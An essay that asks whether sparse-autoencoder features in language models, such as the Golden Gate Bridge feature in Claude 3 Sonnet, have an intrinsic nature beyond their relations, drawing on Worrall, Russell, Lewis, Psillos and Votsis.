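# Structure and intrinsic nature in neural network features

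## What structural realism claims and what a feature is

Structural realism is a family of views in the philosophy of science about how much we can learn about the world from a successful theory. Its best-known form holds that science can discover how unobservable things relate to one another but not what they are in themselves. Philosophers developed the view for physics, with light and electrons in mind, but a similar question arises about neural networks. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, describe the network's internal states in terms of *features*. A feature is roughly a direction in the space of those states, and researchers name it after the inputs that activate it, with labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code".

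Suppose a researcher knows the length of one such feature, its angles to all the other features, every input that activates it, and every change that follows from raising or lowering its strength. Is there anything left to know about it? If so, what is it, and could any experiment detect it? If not, the feature seems to be nothing more than its position in a set of relations, which is odd, since a researcher can print out its numbers and read them.

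### What survived the ether

John Worrall brought structural realism into current philosophy of science with a 1989 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), he wanted to resolve a deadlock between two arguments. Realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Their opponents argue that many past theories predicted well even though, according to current science, their central objects do not exist, and that the same may well prove true of today's theories.

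Worrall's example comes from nineteenth-century optics. Augustin Fresnel held that light is a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid filling all of space, and he worked out how strongly a surface such as glass reflects it. Let *i* be the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it carries on inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface. Leaving signs aside, the height of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming one is

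$$\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{\tan(i-r)}{\tan(i+r)}$$

The sine formula applies to light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, and the tangent formula applies to light that vibrates within that plane. For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, *r* is about 28 degrees, and the formulas give fractions of about 0.30 and 0.09. Brightness is proportional to the square of the height, so the glass reflects about 9% of the first kind of light and under 1% of the second.

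James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field, as physicists came to understand it, has no elastic solid in it. Yet it gives the same two formulas and the same percentages for the same piece of glass. Fresnel took the wave's height to measure the movement of bits of ether, while Maxwell's successors took it to measure the strength of an electric field. Worrall concluded that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". He advised believing what a successful theory implies about relations and being much more careful about its account of the things related. On this view, the success of Fresnel's optics is no miracle, because he had the relations right, and the loss of the ether does not matter, because nobody needed to believe in it.

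The example is unusually neat because old equations rarely survive a change of theory unchanged. More often, physicists recover them as a limiting case of the new ones, as they recover much of classical mechanics from quantum mechanics when the number of particles is large.

Worrall's paper left it unclear whether the things behind the relations have a hidden nature or no further nature. James Ladyman separated the two readings in 1998. *Epistemic structural realism* is the view that people can know the structure of the unobservable world but not its nature. Light, for example, may be something in itself that physics will never reveal. *Ontic structural realism* is the view that structure is all there is, or at least that it is more basic than the objects in it. On this view, someone who has the structure right has missed nothing, or nothing fundamental.

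"Structure" here means the pattern of relations among things, and "nature" means whatever a thing is beyond its place in that pattern. Authors differ on what nature includes, but many mean a thing's *intrinsic* properties, those it has regardless of how it relates to anything else. Stathis Psillos, a critic of the epistemic view, denies that nature and structure can be separated.

Epistemic structural realists also disagree about how much people can know. On a mild version, people can know the properties and relations of unobservable things but not the individuals that have them. On a stricter version, people cannot know the intrinsic properties either. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap went further and held that science establishes only the logical pattern that the relations make, not which relations hold. Russell said that science describes the world up to isomorphism.

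Two systems are *isomorphic* when their members can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between two members of one system exactly when the matching relation holds between their partners in the other. For example, suppose one-way roads run from the town of Arden to Brill and from Brill to Corby, while Dan owes money to Eve and Eve owes money to Fay, and there are no other roads or debts. If we pair Arden with Dan, Brill with Eve and Corby with Fay, the roads match the debts exactly. The two systems have the same structure, so a person who knew only that structure could not tell whether it belonged to roads or to debts. In the case of features, someone in the position Russell described would know the whole pattern of degrees to which some relation holds between features, without knowing that the relation is an angle.

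Very little published work asks these questions about neural networks. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) asks whether researchers should interpret learned features intrinsically or relationally, and sorts five machine-learning papers by the philosophical position each seems to assume. Culcu classifies none of them as structural realist. This is weak evidence about the field, because one person did all the sorting and none of the papers is about the kind of features described below. Culcu also defines structural realism as the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them, which leaves out hidden natures. No published work seems to apply Psillos's argument to features, so anyone who does has to make the case from scratch.

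### Activation vectors and feature directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the network holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the *activation vector*. The *activation space* at one place in the network is the space of all activation vectors that could occur there. The *norm* of a vector is its length, so the norm of (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The *cosine* between two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way. It is their inner product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their norms. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 because they differ only in length, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0 because they are at right angles.

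The idea that a feature is a direction rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) sets out before its experiments. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both are right, the individual numbers in the activation vector need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers have to look for the directions.

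The usual instrument is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on a large stock of recorded activation vectors. It yields a *feature dictionary*, a list of directions whose weighted sums approximate the activations. With the error written out as a term of its own, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, do in their survey of 138 studies, the decomposition is

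$$h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

Here *h* is the activation vector, *b* is a bias vector that is the same for every input, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *z*ᵢ is the strength of that feature on this input, and *e* is the error, the part of *h* that the bias and features don't account for. For example, in two dimensions, let *b* be (1, 0) and let one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) be active at strength 5. The feature contributes (3, 4), so the total is (4, 4). If *h* is (4.1, 3.9), the error is (0.1, −0.1).

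The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the strengths from the activation, and the second half, the decoder, holds the directions and adds them back together. Templeton and colleagues trained both halves to minimise, on average over the data,

$$\|e\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|$$

where the double bars stand for the norm and λ is a number that the researchers choose. The squared error rewards a faithful reconstruction. The other term makes it costly to use features, so that on any given token nearly all the strengths are zero.

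Even a good dictionary leaves things out. In the work of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary. A larger dictionary for the same network can also divide one feature into several. Someone could therefore know everything about every feature in a dictionary without knowing everything about the network, whether or not features have intrinsic natures.

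The length of a feature is partly a matter of convention, because a direction of norm 2 at strength 3 contributes exactly what the same direction contributes with norm 1 at strength 6. Templeton and colleagues rescale every direction to norm 1 and adjust the strengths to compensate. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) instead hold the directions at norm 1 throughout training in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Both methods make all features in the finished dictionary equally long and move any information that the length might have carried into the strengths.

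Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use the word "feature" in two senses, sometimes for a component inside the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge itself. Philosophers call the component the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. McDougall and colleagues call their learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the network supposedly represents. In this report, "feature" means the direction, taken to be a unit of the network's representation, and "content" means what the direction represents.

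### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature so far responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in May 2024. They had trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary.

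The feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, with any bracketed English removed, and on each version this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. It activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. To check the label, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand activating examples on a scale from 0 to 3, and the examples with strong activations all fitted the label well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes written soon afterwards, points out that most of the time when the feature is active,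 the text has nothing to do with the bridge. These findings can both be true if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones, in which case the label describes only the feature's strong activations.

Templeton and colleagues also fixed the feature's strength at ten times its highest observed value, which they call clamping. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Among the features closest to this one by cosine similarity, they found ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

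Researchers in 2026 still extract features by training dictionaries on recorded activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the current variants. Some keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, and others learn a threshold below which a feature counts as off. *Transcoders* learn to reproduce a network component's output from its input, instead of reproducing a single activation. However, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given lower priority to fundamental research on such tools.

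### Three profiles of one feature

There is more than one thing that somebody might mean by knowing all of this feature's relations.

A feature's *geometric profile* is its norm together with its angles, or inner products, with the other features. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this is one norm and 33,554,431 cosines. The geometry shows only that this feature, number 31,164,353, lies close to a feature with some other number. The label "Alcatraz" is not part of the geometry, because somebody gave it to that other feature after looking at what activates it.

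The *causal profile* is the geometric profile plus what activates the feature and what the feature changes, both inside the network and in its output. To find out what it changes, a researcher can alter its strength from *z*ᵢ to some new value *z*ᵢ′ and leave everything else in the activation alone, including the error:

$$h' = h + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the altered vector and compares the results. Setting the strength to zero shows what the feature was contributing. Templeton and colleagues did this for a prompt in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". The features that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" as the next word were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. When they ranked features by average activation instead, leaving aside those that respond to the start of the text, the feature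 for wanting to be alone still came first, but the next ones were for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone". A feature's activation and its effect on the output are separate facts, and its causal profile includes both. The profile also includes what happens in situations that would never arise on their own, such as clamping the feature at ten times its observed maximum.

Activating inputs are treated here as strings of tokens or arrays of pixels, so the causal profile includes the fact that the string "Golden Gate Bridge" activates the feature. The fact that the people who wrote the string were writing about a suspension bridge in San Francisco belongs to the *wide profile*, which adds the feature's relations to the training data and to things in the world. Some of these relations are measurable. For instance, Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often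 in the training data almost always had a feature in the dictionary, while those mentioned rarely or never did not. They could not tell how much of this was due to the data that trained the model and how much to the very similar data that trained the dictionary.

Whether anything is left to know about a feature may depend on which of these profiles counts as full. A researcher with only the geometric profile has a very large table of numbers and apparently no way to tell that any of them concern a bridge. With the causal profile as well, the researcher would have almost everything an interpretability laboratory can measure, and the only facts left would be about the feature's connection to the actual bridge or about the vector in its own right. If the researcher also had the wide profile, any remaining fact could not be about inputs, effects, training data or the outside world, and it is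 hard to say what sort of fact it would be.

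## The view that relations leave a feature's nature unknown

Even from a feature's complete causal profile, we might learn only what the feature does, and not what it is. Several philosophers have argued that all scientific knowledge has this limit. They were writing about matter, and some of their arguments apply to neural network features much better than others.

### From surviving relations to hidden natures

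One argument comes from the history of science. Henri Poincaré, the French mathematician in whose work Worrall found his structural realism, wrote in the early 1900s that discarded theories had captured the "true relations" between "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes". In thermodynamics, for example, the second law survived the change from Sadi Carnot's treatment of heat as a fluid to Rudolf Clausius's treatment of it as a motion of particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from chemistry. Chemists once held that a burning thing gives off a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier argued that it takes up oxygen instead. Both theories class burning and breathing as the same kind of process, and the smelting of ore as the reverse process.

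Interpretability researchers have reason to follow Worrall's advice and trust the relations more than the objects, because their account of features is young. If a better account replaces it, text about the Golden Gate Bridge will presumably still shift the activations in much the same way, and pushing them that way will still make the model talk about the bridge. The claim that direction number 31,164,353 is one of the network's own units is less secure. But more experiments might settle whether researchers have found the right units, whereas Poincaré thought that his objects would stay hidden for good.

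Bertrand Russell argued for permanent ignorance without relying on past mistakes. He held that people have direct access only to their own perceptions, and that different perceptions have different causes. If the relations among perceptions match the relations among their causes, people can work out the pattern of the causes, but not what the causes are like. In 1927 he wrote that physics aims to discover the "causal skeleton of the world". He made an exception for sensations, whose intrinsic quality he thought people know by having them. Grover Maxwell, a later philosopher of science, made the same point by saying that God could have created a world with the same causal structure as this one but with different events in some of the positions.

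Rae Langton found a related argument in Kant and named its conclusion Humility. People learn about a thing only through its effects on them or their instruments, and it has those effects because of its causal powers. But a thing with the same intrinsic properties would have had different powers under different laws of nature. Langton concludes that the powers do not reduce to the intrinsic properties, and therefore that someone who knows only the powers does not know the intrinsic properties. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties*, James Van Cleve replied that this last step needs more support. Smoke does not reduce to fire, for instance, yet people learn about fires from smoke.

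Langton's claim of ignorance covers only intrinsic properties that are not themselves made up of causal or structural properties. People can know other intrinsic properties, such as having a brain. Frank Jackson argues that there is reason to believe in the properties Langton describes even if nobody can know them, because without them it would be a mystery what stands in the causal relations that science describes.

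### The Ramsey sentence

Maxwell also wanted to explain how people can talk about things that they never perceive. His answer was that they do so by description, and he used a device invented by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1929. Suppose a theory has the form

$$\Pi(O_1,\ldots,O_n;\ T_1,\ldots,T_m)$$

where the *O*s are terms for things that people can observe, and the *T*s are theoretical terms such as "electron". To form the *Ramsey sentence*, replace each *T* with a variable and put "there is" in front:

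$$\exists t_1 \ldots \exists t_m\ \Pi(O_1,\ldots,O_n;\ t_1,\ldots,t_m)$$

In words, there are things, *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, that relate to one another and to observable things in the way the theory requires. Anyone who accepts the Ramsey sentence must still accept that unobservable things exist, but no longer has names for them. Every consequence of the theory that uses only *O* terms also follows from its Ramsey sentence.

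For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a very small theory might be "Text about the bridge raises *F*, and *F* raises the probability of the words 'Golden Gate'", where *F* names a property of the network's internal state. Its Ramsey sentence is

$$\exists X\,(\text{text about the bridge raises } X \ \wedge\ X \text{ raises the probability of "Golden Gate"})$$

or, in English, "There is a property that text about the bridge raises and that raises the probability of the words 'Golden Gate'." A full version would need a variable for each of the 33,554,432 features in the dictionary, with clauses for all their angles, activating inputs and effects. It would then contain the causal profile of every feature at once, without naming any of them.

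The word "raises" keeps its ordinary meaning here. Russell's strict position would replace it with a variable too, and Max Newman objected in 1928 that a sentence of that kind is almost trivially true.

### Lewis's argument from swapped properties

David Lewis's "Ramseyan Humility", published in 2009 after his death, uses Ramsey's device to make the most detailed argument for Humility. The argument concerns *fundamental* properties, the simple ones that make up everything else. Mass and electric charge are the usual candidates.

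Lewis imagines that physics is finished. Its final theory, *T*, names every fundamental property that does anything. The rest of our language, which he calls the O-language ("O" for "old"), is rich enough to describe every possible observation. But it has no names for fundamental properties and can only describe them by their roles, as in "whatever makes electrons repel one another". Better instruments would not remove the ignorance Lewis describes, because he assumes scientists already have every observation they could ever make.

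He then points out that *T* and its Ramsey sentence logically imply the same O-language sentences, so every successful prediction of *T* is also a prediction of its Ramsey sentence. Lewis infers that no evidence can support *T* without supporting its Ramsey sentence equally.

The next step is to show that different properties could make the same Ramsey sentence true. Lewis thinks that the laws of nature could have been different and that any fundamental property could have played any other's role, at least within the same broad category. *Three Arguments For Humility* illustrates this with a toy world that has just two fundamental properties, A and B, and one law, that As cause Bs. In a second world, A and B are swapped everywhere they occur, and the law is that Bs cause As. Both worlds contain the same roles, filled by different properties. If the swap does not change what anyone experiences,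 which Lewis also has to assume, nobody could tell which world they were in.

Lewis concludes that there is a fact about which property fills each role and that nobody can know it. If "charge" just means "whatever fills the charge role", then the statement that charge fills that role is true in both of the swapped worlds, so someone who knows it knows only that some property fills the role, not which one.

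Lewis thinks we can't know a property's *quiddity* (a term from medieval philosophy meaning "whatness"), which is what makes it the property it is, apart from anything it does. Schaffer (2005), in *Quiddistic Knowledge*, calls two worlds "merely quiddistically different" if they differ only in which properties have which powers. Philosophers disagree about whether quiddities have any qualities of their own. David Armstrong thought there was nothing to a quiddity beyond "bare numerical identity and difference", so that quiddities differ only in being distinct from one another. Russell thought the hidden natures had real qualities, like those of sensations.

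Lewis's argument has gaps. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, objects to the move from shared logical consequences to shared evidence. "I have a hand" and "I have something" have the same logical consequences in a language without the word "hand", but only the first gives any reason to expect that I have a limb. Leuenberger (2010), in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, finds an unstated premise that nothing in the O-language can distinguish two worlds with the same structure, and thinks this premise is implausible.

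Schwarz finds a simpler version of the argument more convincing than the one Lewis wrote down. Imagine a world just like ours except that another property, "schmass", does everything that mass does here. Every test for mass would give the same result in that world, so no test shows that our world has mass rather than schmass.

Schaffer accepts that such worlds are possible but denies that they prevent knowledge. He argues that nobody can run a test to rule out being a brain in a vat either, and that whatever explains how people know they have hands will also explain how they know which properties exist. If the vat story is a worse explanation of experience than the ordinary one, perhaps schmass is a worse explanation than mass. Dustin Locke replies that people choose between explanations by looking at how they differ, and that the mass and schmass stories have no such difference. This seems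 right if quiddities are as bare as Armstrong thought, because then neither story is simpler or more informative than the other.

### What changes when the internals are readable

A neural network is much easier to inspect than an electron. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can print them all, run the model on a prompt, record every activation, and change any activation to see what happens. People who use a commercial model through a website usually can't do this, but only because the company keeps the weights private.

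Russell's and Maxwell's argument is much weaker when applied to features. Physicists had to infer the electron from its effects, just as a chatbot's user would have to infer its internal states from its replies, but a researcher with the weights can examine those states directly. Researchers must still infer that a particular direction is a unit of the network's representation, and they can test this by changing the direction's strength.

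Lewis's swap can be carried out visibly in a small network. In one example, a layer has two units, and text about the bridge sets their activations to (5, 0). The weights from these units to the word "bridge" are (2, 0), so the word gets a score of 5 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 10. Exchanging everything that goes into and out of the two units produces a second network. The same text now produces activations of (0, 5), the weights to the word are (0, 2), and the score is again 10. The two networks give the same output for every input, and the short Ramsey sentence about the bridge feature is true of both, but the direction that fills the role is (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second.

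Someone who sees only inputs and outputs is in the situation Lewis describes. But a researcher who prints the activations can see which network is which. Lewis assumed that the O-language can name the things that fill the roles only by those roles. Interpretability researchers can name a direction independently of its role, by writing out its entries.

Lewis could reply that the printout only adds information about the role. Whittle (2006) notes in *On an Argument for Humility* that Lewis would say the same about perception, because to learn how a property looks or feels is to learn one more of its effects. An entry in a printout is also an effect of something in a computer's memory, and "first unit" and "second unit" are places in an ordering. Langton could make the same reply, because a readout is one way the hardware affects an instrument. The question would then be what in the hardware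 fills the role of being a 5.

A computer's main memory usually stores numbers as patterns of electric charge, and an engineer can explain how. On Whittle's account of Lewis, if something known only by its role has parts, people can learn more about it by studying those parts. Lewis's argument therefore leads to permanent ignorance only for properties that have no parts. A feature in a large model is a direction with thousands of entries, each stored by physical states that have parts of their own. The argument therefore applies directly only at the most basic level, to charge or whatever physics eventually finds beneath it, and not to the feature itself.

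### Whether the remaining ignorance is about the feature

Lewis thought that if nobody knows which fundamental properties there are, then nobody fully knows the things made out of them, in a demanding sense of "know". On this view, a researcher who has read every number in the network still does not fully know the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the feature depends on charge and nobody knows the quiddity of charge.

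Whittle doubts that this ignorance extends to larger-scale properties, because their identity may not depend on which fundamental properties underlie them. *Three Arguments For Humility* raises a similar possibility for water. If something is water because of how it works above the level of fundamental physics, we may be able to know what water is without knowing any quiddities.

Features are a better case for this reply than water. A company can move a model to a different make of chip, or copy its weights from memory to a magnetic disk and back, and the bridge feature will still have the same entries and, apart from small rounding differences, the same causal profile. Jackson argued for Humility by imagining two fundamental properties that alternate in one role without anyone noticing. Engineers change what fills a feature's role whenever they change the hardware, and nobody concludes that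 the model has a new feature. If replacing charge with magnetism leaves the feature unchanged, then replacing charge with a property undetectably different from it should too. The quiddity of charge is an unknown fact about the chip, and it is hard to see why it should count as part of the feature's nature.

Lewis's argument does not support the further claim that a feature has a quiddity of its own, beyond its entries and its hardware, because his argument concerns simple properties. The usual reason for believing in hidden natures is that something has to stand in the relations, but this does not support the claim either, because the vector and the chip already stand in them.

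Whittle thinks even ignorance about fundamental properties matters very little. A historian who knows everything Napoleon did can say who he was, even though some other possible person might have done the same things. Similarly, someone who knows that exactly one property fills a role can say which property it is by describing the role. They lack only knowledge of a bare identity with no further content, which Whittle calls "a rather esoteric, minimal epistemic limitation". Locke defends Lewis's stricter standard in *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility*, arguing that in at least one legitimate sense of "identify", a person must be able to rule out the other possible occupants of the role. Both could be right, since people use the word in more than one way. By Whittle's standard, a researcher who gives the bridge feature's number in the dictionary and its list of entries has identified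 it.

This ignorance makes no difference to someone studying how the network works. The swapped worlds in Lewis's argument agree, by design, about every activation, every output and every result of clamping a feature, so overlooking a quiddity could not make a prediction or an experiment go wrong. The ignorance might matter to someone who wanted to know whether the network has experiences and who agreed with Russell that the hidden natures of matter help to make up experience. But that would be ignorance about the intrinsic nature of the chip's matter, and the same gap would exist for any other physical object.

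## Psillos's argument that nature cannot be separated from structure

The arguments for hidden natures all assume that a thing's nature is separate from the pattern of its relations, so that people could know the pattern without knowing the nature. Stathis Psillos rejects this assumption. He defends ordinary scientific realism, the view that science can discover what unobservable things are like as well as how they are related. If his argument works for features, a researcher who has completely described a feature has no reason to worry that the description has missed its nature.

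Psillos credits Worrall with the important insight that nobody has to believe every part of a successful theory equally, as Votsis (2014) notes in *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, a thesis that defends epistemic structural realism. But Psillos and Worrall disagree about which parts to believe. Worrall trusts what a theory implies about structure, while Psillos trusts whatever actually contributed to the theory's successful predictions, including claims about natures.

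Psillos began his criticism of Worrall's structural realism in a 1995 paper. According to *Reconsidering Structural Realism* (2003), he questioned there whether the view fits the historical cases that Worrall offered in its support. His 1999 book, *Scientific Realism*, contains the argument that nature cannot be separated from structure. In *Is Structural Realism Possible?* (2001), he added a reason to think that people can know the properties of unobservable things.

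### The argument in steps

Psillos states the argument in a few sentences and doesn't number his premises. Put together from the book and the 2001 paper, it goes roughly like this:

1. To say what a thing is, a scientist says how it is structured, which means giving its properties and its relations to other things.
2. Once someone has specified all of a thing's properties and relations, there is nothing more to say about what it is.
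3. So a thing's nature is not something over and above what such a specification contains.
4. Scientists come to know unobservable things through what those things do, and a thing's properties contribute to what it does.
5. So scientists can know a thing's properties as well as its relations, and its nature is no less knowable than its structure.

The first three steps come from the book, where Psillos writes that an exhaustive specification "leaves nothing left out" and that talk of anything further is obscure. He compares such talk to the medieval language of "forms" and "substances", which he thinks the seventeenth-century scientific revolution overthrew. He also states the conclusion as the claim that nature and structure form a continuum.

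The fourth step comes from the 2001 paper, where Psillos says that the first-order properties of unobservable things (properties of the things themselves, not of their properties) are "part and parcel of their causal role". If physicists know about electrons because of what electrons do, it would be strange to exclude from that knowledge the properties that explain why electrons do it.

Psillos needs this step because a complete specification could exist without anyone being able to write it down. Lewis could accept that a full list of a particle's fundamental properties leaves nothing out, but he would add that nobody can tell whether the list should contain mass or schmass, an imaginary property that does everything mass does. The first three steps therefore rule out a nature hidden behind a thing's properties, but they don't answer Lewis's worry that people can't tell which properties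 a thing has. To answer it, Psillos has to say that knowing a property by its causal role is a way of knowing that property. Whittle and Locke disagree on this point.

### What physicists learned about mass

Psillos uses mass as an example. He says that physicists discover more about the nature of mass by discovering more about its properties, and the history of physics illustrates this.

In Newton's mechanics, mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration. A force of 12 newtons accelerates a 3-kilogram body at 4 metres per second squared, but a 6-kilogram body at only 2. Mass also determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body. Near the ground, the pull is about 29 newtons on the lighter body and 59 on the heavier one. The heavier body resists acceleration twice as much but is pulled twice as hard, so in a vacuum both fall at the same rate. Einstein later found that a body at rest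 has an energy equal to its mass times the square of the speed of light, or about 90 trillion joules per gram.

Each of these discoveries relates mass to something else, such as force, acceleration or energy. Physicists also seem to have learned more about what mass is from each one. Suppose a physicist knew all of these facts and every other fact of this kind that anyone will ever discover, and a philosopher told her that she still did not know the nature of mass. She could fairly ask what sort of discovery would reveal it.

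However, the example is less helpful to anyone who thinks a thing is nothing but its relations. Mass is a standard example of an intrinsic property, because most people suppose a body would keep its mass even if it were alone in the universe. If they are right, physicists used relations to learn about a property that isn't a relation. Psillos can accept this, since he wants to show that people can know the properties of things, not to eliminate those properties.

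### Whether the distinction can be restored

Redhead agrees in *Quests of a Realist* (2001), a review of Psillos's book, that a thing's structural properties are part of its nature, but calls the point "a semantic red herring". Redhead thinks structural realists can use "nature" to cover everything about a thing, and then claim that we can know only the structural part.

Votsis defends the distinction more directly. He concedes that Worrall never explained what he meant by "nature", and proposes a definition based on Russell: a thing's nature is whatever an isomorphic description leaves out. Two laws of physics show what he has in mind. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. In Coulomb's law, the electrical force depends on their charges in the same way:

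$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F = k\,\frac{q_1 q_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law have the same form, apart from the direction of the force. Someone who knew only that form could not tell whether a law concerned masses or charges, so on this definition the difference between mass and charge belongs to nature. The definition is clear, and it does separate nature from structure.

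Votsis also objects to the word "continuum". A continuum runs between two opposite ends, as temperatures run from cold to hot. If structure is part of nature, or the whole of it, the two are not opposite ends. He allows that Psillos might mean only that there is no privileged place to draw a line between them. This seems to be the best reading, and Psillos could drop the word without losing any step of his argument.

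In the 2001 paper, Psillos asks where structural realists would set the limit of knowledge. They might hold that people can know everything except individual things. They might also exclude the first-order properties of those things, or both the properties and the relations. Psillos thinks that only the third view sets a principled limit, and that this limit is unjustified because properties help make up the causal roles by which people know things.

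Votsis (2005), in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, replies that epistemic structural realists think people can know all of these up to isomorphism, and so are not totally ignorant of any. For example, a scientist might know that three objects have a property P, two have a property Q, and a relation R holds between the objects with P and those with Q, without knowing which properties P and Q are or which relation R is.

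### What Psillos can answer

Defining "nature" doesn't show that anyone is ignorant of what the word covers. Psillos makes a similar point in his answer to Redhead, published in the same symposium. A proton has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron. Nothing has more mass than itself, no two things each have more mass than the other, and if A has more mass than B and B has more than C, then A has more than C. The relation "is taller than" has the same abstract pattern. So the fact that the proton and the electron differ in mass, and not in height, is a fact about nature on Votsis's definition.

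Psillos asks how anyone could have evidence for the pattern alone. Physicists believe the relation has this pattern because they believe it is a comparison of masses. Their evidence supports the specific relation and, through it, the pattern. They can then retreat to the claim about the pattern, which is safer because it asserts less. But Psillos thinks a structural realist who recommends only this retreat has given up the claim that nobody can know more than structure, and is offering "a mere word of caution".

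Votsis (2012), in *How Not to Be a Realist*, accepts that people can tell mass from charge, but says they do so by context, since they measure mass with a balance and charge with an electrometer. He also counts any measurable quantity, including the height of a light wave, as observable in a broad sense. His epistemic structural realism restricts knowledge only of what is unobservable, so measurable quantities don't count against it. In Fresnel's optics, the restriction applies only to the question of what is vibrating.

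This makes the view much easier to defend, but it also gives Psillos most of what he wants, because the properties he thinks people can know, such as mass, are mostly ones they can measure.

Psillos and Votsis also disagree about causal roles. Votsis argues that a property can be essential to a causal role without being knowable. Suppose a man mugs you because he is evil by necessity. You can know that somebody mugged you without knowing this about him. The example shows that the victim may not know important properties of a cause, but it doesn't show that nobody could discover them, since the police often learn a good deal about a mugger later.

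Votsis argues from colour vision that the ignorance is permanent. If one object looks red and another green, an observer can infer that their surfaces differ in some way but not what the difference is. A microscope might reveal how the parts of each surface are arranged, but the observer would then know only how the parts are related. Votsis concludes that closer inspection always reveals more relations and never the things that stand in them. Psillos would presumably say that someone who learns how a surface is built, and why it reflects the light it does, has learned what the surface is like. The history of mass supports him, since it is hard to describe what physicists learned about mass except as learning what it is like.

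Psillos also argues that some non-structural parts of Fresnel's theory survived in Maxwell's, including the principle that energy is conserved. Votsis points out that this is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can draw a clear line between structure and everything else. Votsis also thinks the example fails, because in Fresnel's day the principle was that the sum of each body's mass times the square of its speed stays the same, which is a mathematical relation between measurable quantities. Psillos could reply to the first objection that he uses the structural realists' own distinction for the sake of argument. The example would then be weak evidence against them, but its weakness would not undermine his argument about natures.

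### Two directions of collapse

If nature and structure can't be separated, epistemic structural realism has to change, because it says that people know structure but not nature. Psillos thinks it then amounts to ordinary scientific realism. David Papineau, another philosopher of science, agrees. He argues that people have access to unobservable things only through theories, so Worrall's advice to believe only structural claims is "no restriction at all". On this view, people do know natures, because learning how a thing is structured is learning its nature.

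According to Votsis's thesis, James Ladyman relied partly on Psillos's objection when he argued in 1998 that epistemic structural realism fails and that philosophers should take structure to be "primitive and ontologically subsistent". On this view, called ontic structural realism, there are no natures beyond structure for anyone to know.

Psillos and Ladyman can both say that nothing about a thing's nature remains hidden, but for different reasons. Psillos believes in things that have properties and stand in relations, and he can say that we learn their nature along with their structure. Ladyman aims to do without the things and keep only the relations, which leaves no further nature to learn. The claim that nature and structure can't be separated does not show which of them is right. Otávio Bueno, who also reviewed Psillos's book, complained that its objections do not apply to the ontic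 version of structural realism. Psillos conceded that he had neglected that version, and in 2006 he published a separate case against it.

Votsis thinks that Ladyman gave up on epistemic structural realism too quickly, and that Psillos's argument could lead back to it. If saying what a thing is means saying how it is structured, then Psillos himself seems to claim knowledge only of structure. Votsis expects Psillos to reply that he means *concrete* structures, which are particular things standing in particular relations, and not the abstract pattern that isomorphic systems share. This is a good reply, because knowing a concrete structure involves knowing more than the abstract pattern. The roads between Arden, Brill and Corby have the same abstract structure as the debts among Dan, Eve and Fay, but a traveller who knows the concrete structure knows that they are roads.

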